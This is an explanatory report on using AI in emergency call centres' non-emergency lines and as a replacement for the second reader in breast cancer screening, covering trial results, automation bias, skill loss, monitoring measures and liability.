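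The best argument for AI on the non-emergency line is that often no dispatcher is free to answer. Before Snohomish County, Washington, introduced its assistant, callers could wait 10 to 15 minutes, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. Some people ring that line with a real emergency. Suppose 100 of them used to wait three minutes for a dispatcher who recognised every case. An AI that recognised 95 immediately would get those callers help sooner, but it might send the other five to a website. Whether that is an improvement depends on how urgently the 95 needed help and what happened to the other five.

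Trigger words will not catch every emergency. A caller who says her husband has gone grey and won't wake up has used neither "breathing" nor "fire". San Diego's system analyses the whole statement instead of searching for keywords, which should work better but is harder to check in advance.

Most managers say they do not intend to replace anyone with AI. Steven Summerlin, who runs the 911 centre in Norfolk, Virginia, does not expect AI to handle emergency calls during his career, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). But some people favour replacement. Police lieutenant Tyler Jamison argues in *Smart dispatching* that moving away from human dispatchers "in most instances" could solve many of the problems call centres face. He would keep people for oversight and unusual cases.

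Those people would need skills that they could no longer practise every day, which is the irony Bainbridge described. A centre could also lose experienced staff without dismissing any, by leaving vacancies open or filling them with less-trained people. Ten of San Diego County's 17 vacancies are for new home-based jobs handling non-emergency calls, with lower pay and shorter training. On the other hand, experienced dispatchers may stay longer if AI makes the job less exhausting. The county's commander hopes they will, but it is too early to tell.

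### What to measure before AI handles calls alone

Call centres mostly publish the share of calls their AI handles. That share can rise because the AI is helpful or because it fails to transfer calls that need a person. Four other measurements would give more information about safety.

Staff have to look for missed emergencies among the calls the AI kept. Suppose a line receives 1,500 calls a day, one in 200 is an emergency, and the AI keeps 300 calls a day. About 300 emergencies would arrive in 40 days. If reviewers listened to all 12,000 calls the AI kept in that time and found no emergency, the AI would probably be missing fewer than 1% of emergencies. At three minutes a call, the review would take 600 hours, which a large centre could manage. By the same arithmetic, New Orleans's "100 percent" means little without the number of calls audited. Centres should also check whether callers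 rang 911 soon afterwards, since reviewers can miss emergencies too. They should give reviewers short monitoring shifts and planted errors, which help anyone who monitors a reliable machine.

Centres should measure response time from when the AI picks up to when a person who can send help starts talking to the caller. If they only measure how fast the AI answers, someone reporting a heart attack could wait two minutes in a queue and the call would still count as answered instantly. Centres should report this time separately for emergencies, and give the slowest cases as well as the average.

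**Results by language.** A system that speaks 30 languages may still fail to recognise emergencies in some of them. If 5% of the 300 emergencies were in Vietnamese, the centre would have only 15 to judge by. Even if the system missed none of those, its true miss rate for Vietnamese emergencies could be as high as 18%. A centre would therefore need test calls from fluent speakers, including some with strong accents or in distress.

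**Surges and outages.** An AI can answer hundreds of callers at once, but the same few dispatchers still have to handle the emergencies. Snohomish County's assistant went live on the day of a major storm, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*, so the county may have unusually useful records of how long callers with emergencies waited for a dispatcher.

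Outages matter more when staffing depends on the AI. In Copenhagen, the software missed a quarter of all calls because its server was too small. This was tolerable because dispatchers were answering every call anyway. Norfolk's AI handles more than 40% of non-emergency calls, according to WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*. If a centre had only enough non-emergency staff for the remaining 60%, an outage would suddenly give them two-thirds more calls. Centres could test whether their staff would cope by switching the AI off for an hour on a busy evening, with extra call-takers standing by.

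## AI in place of a second reader in breast screening

Breast screening programmes have much better evidence for using AI than emergency call centres, which have mostly relied on their own tests when they let AI answer callers. The screening evidence includes a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. In the trial, a radiologist still read every scan, and AI replaced the second radiologist only for scans it rated as less risky.

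### Why two people read each scan

European guidelines recommend that two people read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, because one reader misses some visible cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Swedish screening normally finds about five per 1,000, so the second reader increases the number of cancers found by roughly a tenth. At that rate, a programme needs about 2,300 extra readings to find one more cancer.

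Programmes differ in how the two readers work together. In Germany they read independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second reader sees the first reader's assessment, which makes it easier to copy. Two radiologists there discuss difficult scans at a consensus meeting. British centres send disagreements to arbitration, and some also send every case the readers want to recall, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, which makes a second reading of every scan hard to sustain.

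### How the Swedish trial divided the scans

The trial, known as MASAI, ran in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman's scan either to standard double reading or to reading with an AI system called Transpara, as Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined who read it:

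- One radiologist read scans with scores from 1 to 9.
- Two radiologists read scans with a score of 10.
- For the riskiest 1%, radiologists also had instructions to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The radiologists knew the AI's score from the start. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans it scored 8 or higher, but radiologists were told to read each scan before switching the marks on.

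About 92% of the women in the AI group had one reader instead of two. The AI did not clear or recall anyone by itself. Besides replacing a reader, it helped the remaining radiologist with its scores and marks. The trial tested single reading, scores and marks together, so it can't show how well a single reader would have done with only the scores or only the marks.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
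|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The last three rows come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of healthy women it cleared.

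Most of these radiologists were very experienced, and only those with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. They worked at one centre with one make of scanner. A programme with less experienced radiologists or different scanners might do worse.

### Cancers found between screenings

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that a doctor diagnoses before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The researchers chose the interval cancer rate as the trial's main outcome because finding more cancers at screening is not always good. Some breast cancers grow too slowly to ever harm the woman, so treating them harms her unnecessarily. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, so a rise in their rate would suggest that single reading was missing dangerous cancers.

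The trial tested for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI-supported reading passed because even 18% more is within the margin. But the interval also includes no difference, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

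Setting the margin meant judging how many extra missed cancers a large saving in work would justify. The double-reading group had about 93 interval cancers, so the margin allowed for about 19 more among a similar number of women. A patient might well have chosen a stricter limit.

The interval cancer rate is also an imperfect measure of mistakes, because it includes tumours that became visible only after the scan. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reviewed the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists could see signs of cancer in the scans of 37 women (31%). If that share is typical, a programme could miss 50% more visible cancers and its interval cancer rate would rise by only about 15%, which is within the Swedish margin. This probably didn't happen in Sweden,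 given how many more cancers the AI group found.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Some might never have caused harm, and the AI group may have had a few more cancers by chance. All of these count as successes in the sensitivity figure, so the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% somewhat exaggerates how many dangerous cancers AI helped to catch.

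Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, the kind for which earlier treatment seems most likely to help. Another 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

### Leaving low-risk scans unread

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a trial in Córdoba, Spain, that compared standard double reading with an AI-based method on the same 31,301 women's scans. In the AI-based method, Transpara classed scans it scored from 1 to 7 as normal without anyone looking at them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every woman also had the standard double reading, so nobody's care depended on the AI alone.

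The AI strategy needed 64% fewer readings than double reading and found 228 cancers, compared with 198. It also recalled about 220 more women. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the recall rate was non-inferior, but OncoDaily reports that it was not. Recalls rose by nearly 15%, so OncoDaily must be right if the margin was 5%.

Double reading found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, and the AI had labelled 11 of these low-risk. In routine use, no radiologist would have looked at those 11 scans. Nine of them came from tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image. The AI strategy missed about one cancer per 1,000 low-risk tomosynthesis scans, compared with about 0.2 per 1,000 low-risk ordinary mammograms. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a safe threshold for one kind of scan may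 be unsafe for another.

The rate for ordinary mammograms is close to the rate in the Swedish trial. Among the first 40,000 women in the trial's AI group, radiologists found six cancers in 30,464 scans with scores from 1 to 7. At 50 scans an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, radiologists would spend about 100 hours reading for each cancer found. Leaving those scans unread would have removed two-thirds of the remaining reading work and missed six of the 244 cancers found.

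This is a strong argument for letting AI clear some scans alone, especially because people are bad at looking for something so rare. But radiologists also consider the symptoms women report. Of the 440 women recalled after a score from 1 to 9, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump. If no radiologist read a scan, the programme would need another way to act on reported symptoms.

The Spanish design also can't show how many interval cancers would have occurred under the AI strategy, because double reading had already found cancers that the AI missed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. That seems right for now, though the Spanish results make it easier to justify a trial, with proper follow-up, of leaving scans unread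 by a radiologist.

Britain's EDITH trial, which began inviting women in November 2026, is much larger and more cautiously designed. Nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years, and a specialist will still see every scan, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* lists three groups, which have standard double reading, AI in place of the second reader, and AI triage. In the triage group, one expert checks the images if the AI rates cancer as unlikely, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026).

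In the group with AI as second reader, AI replaces the second reader even for the riskiest scans, which it did not do in the Swedish trial. People still make the final decision through arbitration. This trial will also compare AI systems from different vendors, which should help show whether the Swedish results depended on one product.

### Readers who trust the score

A single reader is more exposed to the AI's mistakes because no colleague will look at the scan afterwards. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how much wrong suggestions mislead radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In this experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions sharply reduced inexperienced radiologists'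 accuracy. Even the very experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% with right suggestions to 46% with wrong ones.

The 36-point drop in accuracy among experts is too large to dismiss, but the experiment probably overstates the danger in practice. Comparing right suggestions with wrong ones exaggerates the harm, because a right suggestion may raise accuracy above what the radiologist would have managed alone. The experiment also had no patient waiting for the result, and it counted a rating one step away from the correct category as an error even if it would not have changed the woman's care.

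The Swedish researchers expected the AI to bias their radiologists and tried to use that bias. They reasoned that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on scans they knew were low-risk and look harder at scans they knew were high-risk. Despite an instruction to recall women in the riskiest group unless the finding was obviously false, the radiologists recalled only 39% of them.

Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the bias had done no harm. This is reassuring about how radiologists respond to high scores, but trusting low scores too much leads to missed cancers, which don't raise the false-positive rate. The interval cancer results are better evidence about missed cancers, and they were also favourable. Lång and colleagues still warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely on AI too much over time. A two-year trial gives limited evidence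 about how carefully radiologists will read low-risk scans after ten years.

### Skills that fade with use of AI

Programmes also need radiologists who can read mammograms without AI when it fails. The best-known evidence that this ability may decline comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

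The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study was not a randomised comparison of doctors who had and had not used AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose so much skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for a highlighted box, a habit they might drop faster than they could relearn a skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation, which seems fair.

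Even if the loss is real, AI could benefit patients overall. The same review describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss would matter mainly when the AI was unavailable or wrong.

The Swedish screening trial can't show whether mammogram readers lose skill in the same way, because the same radiologists read for both groups. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. Regular sessions without AI may have kept them in practice. If using AI had made them worse at reading alone, the double-reading group's results would have been worse, and the AI would have looked better than it was.

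Subtracting the trial's interim results from its final ones gives a rough check. The double-reading group's detection rate was 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 40,000 women and about 4.6 among the remaining 13,000. That drop is small enough to be chance, so it is only a reason to keep looking.

### Checks after adoption

A screening programme should start by testing the AI on the programme's own scans, because average results from elsewhere can't show how well the AI will perform on them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled results on how often an AI scores a scan with cancer higher than one without. The average was about 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, but the range expected in a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96.

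Past scans are a useful first test of the AI because the programme already knows which women developed cancer, but they aren't enough. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes an NHS test of Google's AI, which did well on 115,973 old mammograms. When researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, the new cases differed enough that the researchers had to reset its threshold. Such a trial is a small burden compared with the harm a wrong threshold could do.

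The developer had calibrated Transpara to give each score from 1 to 10 to about a tenth of scans. Even at the Swedish centre, however, 21% of scans in the trial's interim results scored 1 and only 7% scored 10. This did no obvious harm, but it meant fewer women than planned had two readers.

After adoption, the measures that arrive soonest say least about missed cancers.

| Measure | When it is available | What it can reveal |
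|---|---|---|
| Share of scans with each score | Within days | A change in the software, scanners or women screened |
| Recall rate | Within weeks | Readers becoming more or less cautious |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | Within months | A large fall in detection |
| Interval cancers | After two years or more | Cancers that screening missed |

The Swedish researchers watched the recall rate throughout, because a fall could have meant radiologists were missing cancers. They could also have halted the trial if detection had fallen to three cancers per 1,000 women. That limit would be too low for routine use, because a programme that normally finds five per 1,000 would reach it only after losing 40% of its detections.

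Auditing interval cancers takes a long time and requires data from many women. If a programme screens 50,000 women and expects 78 interval cancers, a 20% rise would bring the total to about 93, which could still be due to chance. Programmes should therefore pool their figures and also examine individual cases. For each interval cancer, radiologists can re-read the earlier scan, preferably mixed in with normal scans so that they don't know which woman developed cancer. They can then compare their findings with the AI's score and the original reader's decision.

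Sending a random sample of low-risk scans to a second reader would find almost no cancers. With one cancer found in every 5,000 such scans, a sample of 2,000 would probably contain none. A programme would learn more about whether its readers were still paying attention by planting old scans with known cancers among the new ones.

Each new version of the software needs its own test. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one product on the same kind of data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. The update therefore improved the AI mainly on cancers that people were already finding, and a programme that tested it only on those would have overestimated the improvement. The Swedish team is keeping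 the trial's mammograms so that it can test later versions against known outcomes. The Spanish tomosynthesis results suggest that hospitals should also test the AI this way when they replace a scanner.

Finally, a programme needs a way to return to double reading. In the Swedish trial, 342 scans went back to standard reading because the software failed to analyse them. This was easy because radiologists were already double-reading half of all scans. If the AI failed for a whole programme, radiologists would have to do about 79% more readings. A programme that had cut its staff in proportion to the reduced workload could not do this. It could delay routine invitations for a few weeks or arrange in advance for neighbouring programmes to share the work, but it should decide which before it lets experienced readers go. Regular sessions without AI would also help keep the remaining readers in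 practice.

### When both the AI and the radiologist miss a cancer

Suppose the AI gives a woman's scan a score of 4, one radiologist clears it in about a minute, and she finds a lump 14 months later. Often nobody is to blame because, if the Swiss review is typical, about two-thirds of interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier scan. But suppose reviewers can see a sign of this cancer on her earlier scan.

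As with a missed brain bleed, the radiologist is at fault if a competent reader would have seen the tumour under the same conditions. Those conditions include the AI's low score, which her employer showed her partly to make her less suspicious. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist when the AI had also missed the abnormality, perhaps because its result looked like a second opinion. The AI's result is a weak second opinion if the radiologist knew it before she looked at the mammogram.

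The programme is responsible for removing the second reader, who might have saved this woman. It has a good defence if its scans, staff and software resemble those in the Swedish trial. Among the first 36,815 women with scores from 1 to 9 in that trial, single readers found 36 cancers. If second readers had found a tenth more, as they usually do, they would have found three or four more cancers, each requiring about 10,000 extra readings. By that stage, screening had found 41 more cancers in the AI group as a whole than in the double-reading group. A programme can reasonably accept a few more missed cancers among low-risk women in order to find many more among other women.

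That defence depends on the checks. If the programme never tested the AI on its own scans, or if nobody investigated when the share of high scores halved after an update, it can't rely on a trial of a system that worked properly. The programme would then deserve more of the blame than a radiologist who read carefully and made an ordinary mistake.

As with AI that answers emergency calls, the developer is responsible for weaknesses it knew about or failed to test for, such as poor results on a particular scanner. One missed cancer does not show that the developer sold a defective product, because every AI system misses some cancers.

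Lång and colleagues argue that leaving the final decision to radiologists is a practical way to meet existing medical and legal requirements, whereas the position of an AI that reads alone is uncertain. Leaving the decision to radiologists also attributes every miss to a radiologist, including misses the programme accepted when it chose its threshold. If programmes stop using people to read low-risk scans, there will be no radiologist to blame for a miss. The Spanish researchers have called for more work on the legal and safety questions this raises. A programme could answer part of the legal question before it starts by stating publicly that it is responsible for every scan the AI clears and agreeing with the developer on who will pay if one of those scans turns out to show a cancer.
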